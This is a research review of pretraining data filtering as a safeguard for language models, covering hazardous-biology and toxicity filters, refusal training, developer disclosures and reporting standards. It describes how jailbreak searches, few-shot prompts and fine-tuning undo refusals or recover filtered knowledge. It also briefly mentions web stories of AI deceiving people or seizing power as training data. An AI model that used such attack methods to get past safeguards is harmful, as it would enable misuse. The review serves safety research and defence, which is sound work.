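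O'Brien and colleagues also noted in 2025 that a person who can search for the right papers could read them without a model's help, which would limit how much the model adds. That argument is weaker for a model that can work as an agent, because it can search and combine far more papers than most people have time to read.

Filtering alone did not stop models from answering the hazardous questions when they were given the abstract, but models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on hazardous papers and then gave them the abstracts as well, none of the defences they tested worked.

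## Why have some studies found that filtering backfires?

The studies in which filtering backfired removed toxic or otherwise harmful text rather than a body of knowledge, and they tested how well later safety measures worked. Models trained on little abusive text were sometimes harder to keep from producing it, or easier to prompt into helping with a harmful request, than models trained on more. These findings don't contradict the good results from filtering hazardous biology, but researchers disagree about why the two kinds of filtering differ. One experiment also suggests that whether filtering helps or hurts can depend on the unit of text removed.

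### Adding toxic text on purpose

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre and colleagues, 2023) found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended this work by examining what happens when developers also try to make the finished model less toxic.

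The researchers added toxic text to a clean corpus instead of filtering it out of a toxic one. They mixed posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, into C4, a web corpus whose makers had already removed most toxic pages. They kept the amount of C4 text the same and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They then trained two copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on each mix.

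They then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two toxicity tests, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and an automatic rater scored the results from 0 to 100. They tried several ways of lowering the scores:

- **Prompting** adds an instruction to be respectful.
- **Steering** finds directions in the model's internal activity that separate toxic from harmless text, and pushes the activity away from toxicity while the model writes.
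- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on examples of good answers.
- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation) trains it to prefer the better of two answers.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean data | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
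| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic before treatment than the clean model, which was trained without it, but less toxic after every treatment. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. At higher percentages, toxicity rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

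The steering rows overstate the 4chan model's advantage, because steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and the same strength harmed this model more. Strong steering raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, but raised the clean model's only from 2.60 to 2.88. A fairer comparison uses settings that leave the two models with similar losses, such as medium steering for the 4chan model (2.85) and strong steering for the clean model (2.88). At those settings, the toxic data helped a lot on ToxiGen, where the 4chan model scored 8.2 against the clean model's 19.8, but not on Real Toxicity Prompts, where it scored 14.3 against 13.3.

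The DPO result is more convincing because the two models had almost the same loss afterwards (2.73 and 2.71) and the 4chan model was clearly less toxic on both tests.

Li and colleagues also tested both models on 200 harmful requests, using a jailbreak attack that automatically searches for text that makes a model comply. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. This is weak evidence that toxic data makes a model harder to jailbreak. The difference is 15 requests, or about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's language ability more, which could itself have made harmful answers rarer.

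### Why toxic text might help

Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to form a distinct concept of it. Researchers often treat a concept inside a model as a direction in its internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|,

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with some harmless concept, pushing the activity one unit away from toxicity also shifts it by 0.8 units along the harmless concept's direction. Steering then does a lot of collateral damage. With an entanglement near zero, it would do almost none.

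The researchers first tested the idea on a tiny model with 12 features and only 4 dimensions. Even with the best possible arrangement, the average entanglement can't fall below √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. Features with few examples in the training data were more entangled than the rest. As more examples of these features were added, their entanglement fell towards the average of the others, about 0.8.

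In the billion-parameter models, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head. On average, the classifiers were slightly more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan data, by 0.67 to 1.18 points (95% interval). That model also had more heads whose classifiers were especially accurate, which matters because steering acts on only the best 30 of its 384 heads.

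The explanation fits steering well, since steering relies on such directions, but it is less obvious why DPO should benefit. The experiment is also an imperfect test of filtering, because a filter on an ordinary web corpus removes a mixture of insults, crime reports and arguments about offensive language, whereas Li and colleagues added a concentrated dose of text from one forum. Restoring what a filter had removed might help less or more than adding the forum text did.

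### Training only on the safest text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did remove text in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on educational web pages, code, maths and synthetic textbooks. Two classifiers scored the text for harm, from 0 (safe) upwards, and the researchers used the higher of the two scores to miss as little unsafe text as possible.

After pretraining, the researchers taught the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because even fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model refuse less often. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the maths training. From the third row on, each row adds something to the row above.

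| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of text scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on text scoring 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus educational text about why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues found that filtering alone made the model five points worse. They conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them.

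The size of the effect is uncertain. If the test had 500 requests, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points by Wang's rule of thumb, so a five-point rise would be only a little more than two standard errors. Random variation between fine-tuning runs would add to the uncertainty.

Before the maths training, both the ordinary model and the one with all the safety data complied with almost no harmful requests. The 43.8% therefore mainly measures how well refusals survived unrelated training. It is weak evidence of whether the filtered model would have been more harmful straight after pretraining.

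The filter was also so strict that it removed anything with a score above 0, which probably included a lot of text that discusses harm without encouraging it. One of the pages that Maini and colleagues rewrote was an archive entry for a postcard of a 1920 lynching. A model can learn from pages like this that people regard such acts as terrible. The additions that lowered the success rate all supplied more text of this kind, as explanations, refusals and moral lessons. So the filter may have backfired because it removed text *about* harm. Training a model on everything except the text that scored 4 or 5 would help to separate these possibilities.

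### Knowledge and propensities

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that their biology filter worked when these filters did not because filtering depends on whether the unwanted behaviour requires precise knowledge. The details of a laboratory technique appear in a small share of documents, and a model that has not read those documents can't easily guess the details. Propensities such as toxicity and willingness to help with a crime don't require such knowledge, and a model can learn to begin an answer with "Sure, here's how" from harmless text such as cookery pages.

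On this view, Maini, Li and their colleagues are right that a model sometimes needs to understand bad behaviour to avoid it, but their point applies only to propensities.

O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues as further support. Lee and colleagues used distillation, training new models of at most 500 million parameters to imitate the outputs of an existing model that had gone through unlearning. According to Rathi and Radford, the new models could match ones trained only on harmless data. A plausible reason is that the new models learned only from the existing model's outputs, so they couldn't pick up knowledge that it still had but no longer displayed. This supports the general idea that a model that never learned something is safer than one trained to suppress it, but it is only indirect evidence about filtering a corpus.

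### A test with harmful requests

To test their hypothesis, O'Brien and colleagues took two instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They attacked the models in several ways, then had GPT-4o grade the answers to 250 harmful requests on whether the model tried to comply and whether its answer would work.

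The filtered model and its variants were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones, and they were substantially more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, which put examples of a model complying with harmful requests into the prompt. Both kinds of model were fairly resistant to the other attacks, which optimised either the text of the prompt or the model's internal activity. Circuit breaking was an effective defence, unlike training the models to give plausible but wrong answers to harmful requests.

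These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't isolate it, because almost everything else changed along with the target.

| | Biology experiments | Harmful-request experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter targeted | Hazardous biology | Toxic and harmful text |
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
| Training to refuse | None before the added defences | Included in instruction training |
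| Longest fine-tuning attack | 10,000 steps on scientific papers | About 1,218 steps on harmful requests and answers |
| Measure | Correct answers to biology questions | Graded compliance with harmful requests |

The difference in size alone could matter, since filtering for knowledge has larger effects on larger models. O'Brien and colleagues caution against assuming that results from such small models apply to leading ones.

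What the studies measured may matter even more. In the biology experiments, a model failed to give a dangerous answer because it lacked the facts. In the harmful-request experiment, the model was supposed to refuse, and the attacks were meant to undo the refusal. A few-shot prompt can show a model how to comply, but its solved examples can't supply the facts needed to answer a new biology question. If the researchers had measured how often the biology models attempted an answer, right or wrong, those models might have looked quite unsafe too.

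The hypothesis also explains only part of the result. If a propensity doesn't depend on particular documents, filtering should have little effect on it. This explains the similar results after fine-tuning, but not why the filtered model was more vulnerable to few-shot prompts. That requires another reason why harmful text helps, such as the clearer concept of toxicity that Li and colleagues propose.

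A better test would train three models of the same size on versions of a single corpus: one unfiltered, one without text on hazardous biology, and one without a similar amount of toxic text. All three would get the same refusal training and the same tests of knowledge and compliance. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the biology filter should durably reduce knowledge of hazardous biology, while the toxicity filter should have little effect on compliance.

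### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering out a subject makes it harder to teach a model to refuse questions about it. A developer might want the model to refuse even if it knows little about the subject, since refusing a question about botulism is better than confidently making up an answer.

Some of their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models had trained on data without medical text. They fine-tuned each model to refuse medical questions in one sentence and to answer ordinary requests normally. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds and repeated the refusal training with three random seeds.

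| Medical text in pretraining | Refusals of medical questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline rate | Baseline rate |
| Medical tokens replaced with a placeholder | About twice the baseline | No notable increase |
| Medical tokens visible, but loss masked | Slightly below the baseline | Did not refuse |
| Medical documents removed | Only slightly above its rate for ordinary requests | Nearly as often as medical questions |

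Since no model can refuse more than 100% of questions, the unfiltered model must have refused at most about half of the medical ones, even after training to refuse them. Replacing medical tokens made this refusal easier to learn, but removing medical documents left a model that could hardly distinguish the questions it should refuse from the rest. A team that tried only document filtering would therefore have concluded that filtering makes a model harder to control, the opposite of what it would have concluded from token removal alone.

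Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a filtered model can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. The model trained with placeholders never encountered the word "catheter" in pretraining, so a question about catheters looks unlike its training data. The model can detect this without understanding medicine. Toxicity filtering leaves a less clear signal, because clean text still contains most of the words that make up insults, though not used as insults.

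They checked this by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. Filtered models were only slightly worse than unfiltered ones at separating medical from non-medical tokens, and the gap closed as the models grew. But the filtered models were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease, as one would expect if all medical text were equally unfamiliar to them. This is a limitation for a developer who filters out all of virology and then wants the model to answer questions about vaccines but refuse questions about enhancing viruses.

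The account explains the success of token removal better than the failure of document filtering, because familiarity alone doesn't explain why a document-filtered model should do *worse* than an unfiltered one. The reason may be that the document filter removes the textbooks and articles that would have taught the model that medical words belong together, but leaves many passing mentions of medicine in pages on other subjects, so the words aren't new to it. Rathi and Radford did not test this explanation. They also did not repeat the pretraining with different seeds, so their three seeds measure only variation in the refusal training.

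The two accounts are compatible because O'Brien and colleagues ask which harmful abilities a filter can prevent, while Rathi and Radford ask which filters leave a model that can still learn to refuse. A document filter could prevent a harmful ability but leave a model that doesn't learn to refuse well, so it tries to answer a dangerous question and gets it wrong. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the researchers measured attempts to comply or useful answers.

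The accounts make different predictions about some propensities. Suppose a corpus contains abuse written in a slang that appears nowhere else, and a filter replaces every word of it with a placeholder. If familiarity is what matters, it should be easy to teach the model to refuse requests in that slang. The distinction between knowledge and propensities gives no reason to expect this. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, and most abuse is harder to identify by its vocabulary.

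### Text about misbehaving AI

A more unusual target for filtering is text about AI itself. Web pages contain many stories and forecasts in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and a model might learn from them that this is how an AI behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) investigates this possibility, which its subtitle calls "Self-Fulfilling (Mis)alignment".

The researchers instead favour adding synthetic text to the existing training mix, which they write does not obviously require filtering the rest. The added text improved the models' alignment on top of the benefits of post-training, with only a marginal effect on general ability. In an online discussion of the work, a team member said that adding positive examples was much more effective than filtering. Filtering could also leave a model ignorant of the risks of AI, making it less useful for safety research and for advising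 policymakers.

This result resembles that of Maini and colleagues, whose largest improvements also came from adding text. It suggests that adding text works better than filtering out stories of misbehaving AI, but it doesn't show that filtering them out makes a model behave worse.

### Anthropic's change of emphasis

Anthropic's first public results on filtering, from Chen and colleagues in August 2025, were encouraging. Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A company that wants to give vetted biologists a more knowledgeable model than it gives everyone else would have to train two models.

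An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse gave further reasons on social media in 2026, and people on an AI safety research forum debated them. According to the employee, removing only text directly related to chemical and biological weapons had fairly small effects on the models' abilities in those areas. Broader filters had mixed results, and an effective one would probably remove so much chemistry and biology that the model would be much less useful to scientists. Models can also increasingly look things up. The company had also tried filtering out text that teaches this kind of research, but did not find the result reassuring enough. It preferred to screen prompts and replies with classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new jailbreak.

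A member of the *Deep Ignorance* team replied that these claims were hard to assess without details. The post didn't say how good the filter was, whether harmless biology text had replaced the removed text, or whether the tests used multiple-choice questions or realistic tasks. It was also unclear which conclusions came from experiments and which from extrapolation. The team member cited the team's own filtered models, which scored near chance on hazardous biology with no notable loss on MMLU's biology questions. They also said that adding general biology text had made up for most of the lost harmless knowledge, although the team's published comparisons don't test that separately.

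Neither side had enough evidence to settle the matter. The Anthropic employee knew of unpublished work on models that are probably much more capable, but gave no figures. *Deep Ignorance* came with published models and scores, but the models had only 6.9 billion parameters and the scores were mostly for multiple-choice questions. Both sides could be right, because a filter that lowers a small model's WMDP score to near chance might still leave a leading model with search tools able to give dangerous help.

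Other commenters argued that a sufficiently capable model could work out the missing knowledge from general science. This is plausible, and if true it would make filtering less useful as models improve, but they offered no experimental evidence.

Kyle O'Brien, co-lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, has also become more cautious. In a forum post from autumn 2026, O'Brien (2026) worried that the paper had painted "a too rosy picture" and that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. One commenter asked which companies. Someone in the thread named Moonshot, a Chinese developer that had announced measures to limit a new model's hacking ability, and thought the results on its private benchmarks looked weak.

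O'Brien's reason was that attackers can get around filtering by fine-tuning or prompting, not that filtering makes models worse. An agent that works around the clock can then help even people who know how to do the work themselves. Anthropic can compensate by relying more on its classifiers. Developers of open-weight models don't have that option, so O'Brien urges them to invest in training methods that would stop a model from learning the dangerous material later or reasoning about it when it appears in a prompt.

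## What would a study have to report for its result to be comparable?

To compare two filters, a reader needs to know what each team removed, how much of the corpus that was, and how the same model would have performed without the filter. Companies publish little of this about the models they release. Researchers publish much more, but most of the filtering studies still have gaps that make their results hard to compare.

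### What developers disclose

Filtering is a common safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists it in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) among the usual ways to limit what a model can do, and GovAI's survey counts it as one of five current safeguard practices. But developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

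To illustrate the range of reporting, the table shows what four companies state where they describe their filtering. It covers OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), both on open-weight models, as well as Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) and Reflection AI's Beam report (November 2026). The gpt-oss row also draws on a companion paper.

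| Report | Target | Method | Amount removed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge | CBRN filters reused from GPT-4o, plus a cut to some biology datasets | About half of several biology datasets, no figure for the filters | No substantial effect, compared with a different model |
| Google, Gemma 3 | Harmful content in general | "Considerable safety filtering" | No figure | None |
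| Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | None | Deduplication and classification | No figure | None |
| Reflection AI, Beam | Personal data and sexual content | Filtering, with detectors for individual harms left for later | No figure | None |

Google lists six kinds of content its models should not produce, such as hate speech and dangerous advice, but doesn't say that its filter removed text of the same kinds. Anthropic's "classification" could mean screening for hazards or picking out well-written pages. The company can clearly measure more than this, because its researchers had published F1 scores for their classifiers and results for pairs of models ten months earlier. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but gives no comparable figure for its filter.

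### OpenAI's comparison without a twin

Only OpenAI, of the four, reports a measured effect, and it is hard to interpret. OpenAI reused the filters from GPT-4o, and its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes them only as safety classifiers and its Moderation API, a tool that flags harmful text. The companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), adds that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

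To find out whether the cut mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model without the same cut. They first trained o4-mini to stop refusing, using the same data as for gpt-oss, so that refusals wouldn't hide its knowledge. The two models did about equally well on both general and biology tests. The researchers conclude that the cut had no substantial effect.

o4-mini is not an unfiltered version of gpt-oss, so this result is not clear evidence against filtering. The models may differ in size, data and training, and any of these differences could have hidden a real effect. If o4-mini's training data had also gone through the CBRN filters, the comparison tested only the halving. Halving is a mild intervention, because a fact that appears in twenty documents will probably still appear in about ten. Roland and colleagues tested a filter that let half of the target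 text through, and it also had only a modest effect. OpenAI's result is therefore compatible with the large effects that O'Brien and colleagues found when they removed most of the target text.

Training a second copy of gpt-oss-120b that differed only in using unfiltered data would have cost about $8.4 million, assuming the same 2.1 million H100-hours as the original at $4 an hour. But gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer hours, so OpenAI could have trained a second copy of it on unfiltered data for roughly a tenth more compute than it spent training the two released models.

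### A reporting list

Ten items would let a reader work out why two filtering results differ.

| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A definition of the target that another team could apply | Two teams use the same name for different targets, such as medicine with and without public health |
| The labelled examples and where they came from | A classifier scores well on synthetic text and misses real documents, or the filter and the test share a source |
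| The threshold, how the team chose it, and how much other thresholds would remove | Another team copies a number that means something else for its own classifier |
| The amount removed in each training phase, in documents and in tokens | A filter looks better when it is only stricter |
| The text that replaced it | Readers blame the filter for losses that come from repeated text or a lack of science |
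| The scores of an unfiltered twin | A weak model looks like a well-filtered one |
| The number of training runs | A lucky run looks like a better filter |
| Results in several test formats | Guessable questions hide part of the effect |
| Results on neighbouring subjects | A broad average hides damage to the closest useful knowledge |
| The recovery cost, with the criterion, the data and the tuning effort | Readers mistake the length of an attack for the cost of a successful one |

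Reporting the first five items takes almost no extra work, because a team has to know them to build the filter. The twin and the repeated runs require a lot of compute. Testing falls in between, and a team can make its tests more useful by publishing the model's answer to every question, not just the average scores. Other researchers could then drop questions they distrust, recalculate the scores, and directly estimate the error in the difference between two models' scores.

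Maiwald and colleagues report almost everything on the list. Their main gap is that they trained each model only once. O'Brien and colleagues also trained each model only once, and they didn't measure how much training it takes to fully recover what filtering removed. They report how much text their main two-stage filter removed from the annealing data, but not from the pretraining data.

A filter's share of training compute depends on the unit used to measure it. O'Brien and colleagues report that their two-stage pipeline used compute equal to 0.83% of training, counted in arithmetic operations. They also report that the filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, which is 2,880 chip-hours, or 18% of the 15,632 that a full training run took. Much of the chips' capacity probably went unused during filtering, and the blocklist stage runs on ordinary processors. Both percentages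 are correct, but a developer planning a budget would also want the second.

In 2025, GovAI published STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations in model reports. A section on filtering could follow the same approach.

Even with good reporting, results would not all be on one scale, because the corpora, models and targets would still differ. Each team could address this by testing a common reference filter on the same corpus as its own filter and reporting the relative performance, for example that its filter did twice as well as the reference. Comparing the filters in a single experiment would be better.

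### A controlled comparison and its cost

Such an experiment would use one corpus, one architecture and one set of tests, and vary three things:

- **The data** would come in five versions: unfiltered, filtered with a blocklist alone, filtered with a classifier at a low threshold, filtered with the same classifier at a high threshold, and filtered by token.
- **The size** would take four values, from 6.9 billion parameters down to about 0.9 billion, halving each time.
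- **The seed** would take three values, with the same three for every version of the data.

All the document filters would draw replacement text from the same reserve of unused pages, so that no model would train on more repeated text than another.

The *Deep Ignorance* project gives a basis for estimating the price. The released models from O'Brien and colleagues required four pretraining runs and about eight annealing runs under the $476,000 contract, and since annealing is one eleventh of a full run, the total is

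4 × 10/11 + 8 × 1/11 ≈ 4.4 full runs.

That comes to about $110,000 per run, which is probably too high because the contract may also have paid for trial runs and restarts. Pricing 15,632 chip-hours at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume gives a lower estimate of about $62,500.

*Deep Ignorance* trained its models on about 80 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, halving the parameters also halves the tokens, so training compute falls by a factor of four. Training one model at each of four sizes, each half the previous one, then takes 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64, or about 1.33, times the compute of the largest run.

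| Design | Models | Equivalent full runs | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 60 | 19.9 | $1.2 million to $2.2 million |
| Three seeds at the smaller sizes, one at the largest | 50 | 9.9 | $0.6 million to $1.1 million |
| The three smaller sizes only | 45 | 4.9 | $0.3 million to $0.5 million |

The cheapest design would cost about as much as the *Deep Ignorance* contract, or less, but the protein experiments suggest that a difference between filters may not show up in small models. The middle design looks like the best value because it would show whether the ranking of filters changes with model size, and its repeated small runs would give a rough idea of the noise in the large ones. Smaller models will score near chance on hazardous biology questions, so the main measure would have to be loss on held-out text about the target, with questions used mostly for the largest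 models.

How many seeds are enough depends on the gap one wants to detect. If filtered models vary as much between seeds as the models that Madaan and colleagues trained did on a science test (a standard deviation of 0.87 points), the difference between two filters, each averaged over *n* seeds, has a standard error of

0.87 × √(2/n).

A gap of two standard errors is 2.5 points with one seed, 1.4 with three and 1.0 with six. The 3.2-point gap between the two thresholds O'Brien and colleagues tried would exceed two standard errors even with one seed, though not by much. Ranking their four strict filters would take at least six seeds per filter, which is hardly worth the money for gaps of about a point.

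### What anyone can already do with the released models

Much of this doesn't require a new set of models. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the project released 18 models with identical training setups apart from the filters and added safeguards, along with 101 saved versions from each pretraining run and 11 from each annealing run. Because the release includes the unfiltered baseline, another team can test a new filter on the same corpus by training only the filtered model, which roughly halves the training needed for a single comparison.

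Researchers can also run new tests on the existing models. Questions on vaccine design or plant viruses would show whether the filters damaged knowledge of the subjects closest to the target, which the published general tests barely cover. Testing the saved checkpoints, which are about 5 billion tokens apart if evenly spaced, could show when in training the filtered and unfiltered models start to differ. With little compute, a team could also measure how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs to recover, which is still unreported, by continuing the fine-tuning until the model matches the baseline or stops improving.

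New tests can't remove some of the models' limits. The models come in one size, were trained with one random seed, work only in English, and were not trained to follow instructions. To study how filtering affects a chat assistant or an agent, researchers would have to train the models further, which EleutherAI suggests as future work.

### Openness and hazard

Some of the details most useful for checking a filter could also help someone misuse the material. Researchers have made different choices about which of these details to publish.

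O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents their filters removed, which amount to a ready-made collection of text on hazardous biology. This seems a reasonable precaution, but it offers modest protection. The underlying corpus is public, and the whole filtering run used 2,880 chip-hours, about $11,500 at $4 an hour. Someone with a similar classifier could rebuild much of the collection for that price or less. The documents also turned out to be a fairly dilute source of fine-tuning data. Because they were withheld, other researchers can't check how many of the removed pages were harmless and must rely on the paper's description.

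WMDP offers its collection of hazardous papers to registered users, but does not share its keyword list or the mapping between papers and questions. Withholding the mapping probably does more harm to comparability, but WMDP could fix this without publishing it. It could divide the papers into two groups and mark a set of questions that draw on only one group. Developers would then build filters from the other group and test them on the marked questions.

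Maiwald and colleagues withheld the most. They released no model weights, no filtered or removed data and no fine-tuning code, because their main finding is that people can undo data filtering cheaply. They describe their methods in detail, and all their protein sequences come from public sources. The case for withholding the fine-tuning code is fairly strong, since the code would save an attacker work. The case is weaker for the unfiltered models, because Meta's original ESM-2 models are already public and were trained for more than three times as many steps. Releasing the pairs of filtered and unfiltered models would let others test different recovery criteria without paying for pretraining.

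*Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, warns that a government could use the same techniques to remove political or historical facts. Few actors have the resources to retrain a model from scratch, but the paper points out that someone who filters a public dataset can influence other models whose developers don't know about the filtering. This is a reason to be careful with general-purpose filtering tools, but also to require more disclosure, because an omission is harder to hide if the publisher of a corpus has to state what it filtered for and how much it removed.

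Researchers who filter for a harmless target such as medicine can publish everything, including the removed documents and every label, without sharing hazardous text. But nobody knows how well results for medicine carry over to hazardous biology, which makes up a much smaller share of web text. A team could test this with one more training run, by filtering the *Deep Ignorance* corpus for medicine and comparing the new model with the existing baseline and biology-filtered models.

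For a hazardous target, a team can publish the distribution of its classifier's scores together with the results of labelling a random sample from each range. Here is an invented example for a million documents:

| Classifier score | Documents | Share of the sample on target | Estimated on-target documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 950,000 | 0.1% | 950 |
| 0.01 to 0.5 | 40,000 | 10% | 4,000 |
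| Above 0.5 | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 |

The table contains no hazardous text, but a reader can calculate how the filter performs at either threshold. Removing everything above 0.5 gives a precision of 80% and a recall of 8,000 / 12,950, or 62%. Removing everything above 0.01 lowers precision to 24% and raises recall to 93%. The top row is the hardest to get right. If 0.5% of the low-scoring documents were on target instead of 0.1%, recall at the lower threshold would be only 72%, so the team would have to label a large sample from that row and report its size.

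Companies that won't publish even this could let a trusted outside body examine their filtering. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (GovAI, September 2026) that such arrangements can allow a deeper look at risks that depend on a company's internal systems. For filtering, an assessor could label a random sample of the documents that the filter kept, then give the filtered model and its unfiltered twin a set of private questions. If the assessor used the same questions and procedure at several companies and published only the scores and counts, the results would be much easier to compare than anything now in a model card. But if a company never trained an unfiltered twin, even of a small version of its model, the assessor could count what the filter missed but couldn't tell how the filter changed the model.
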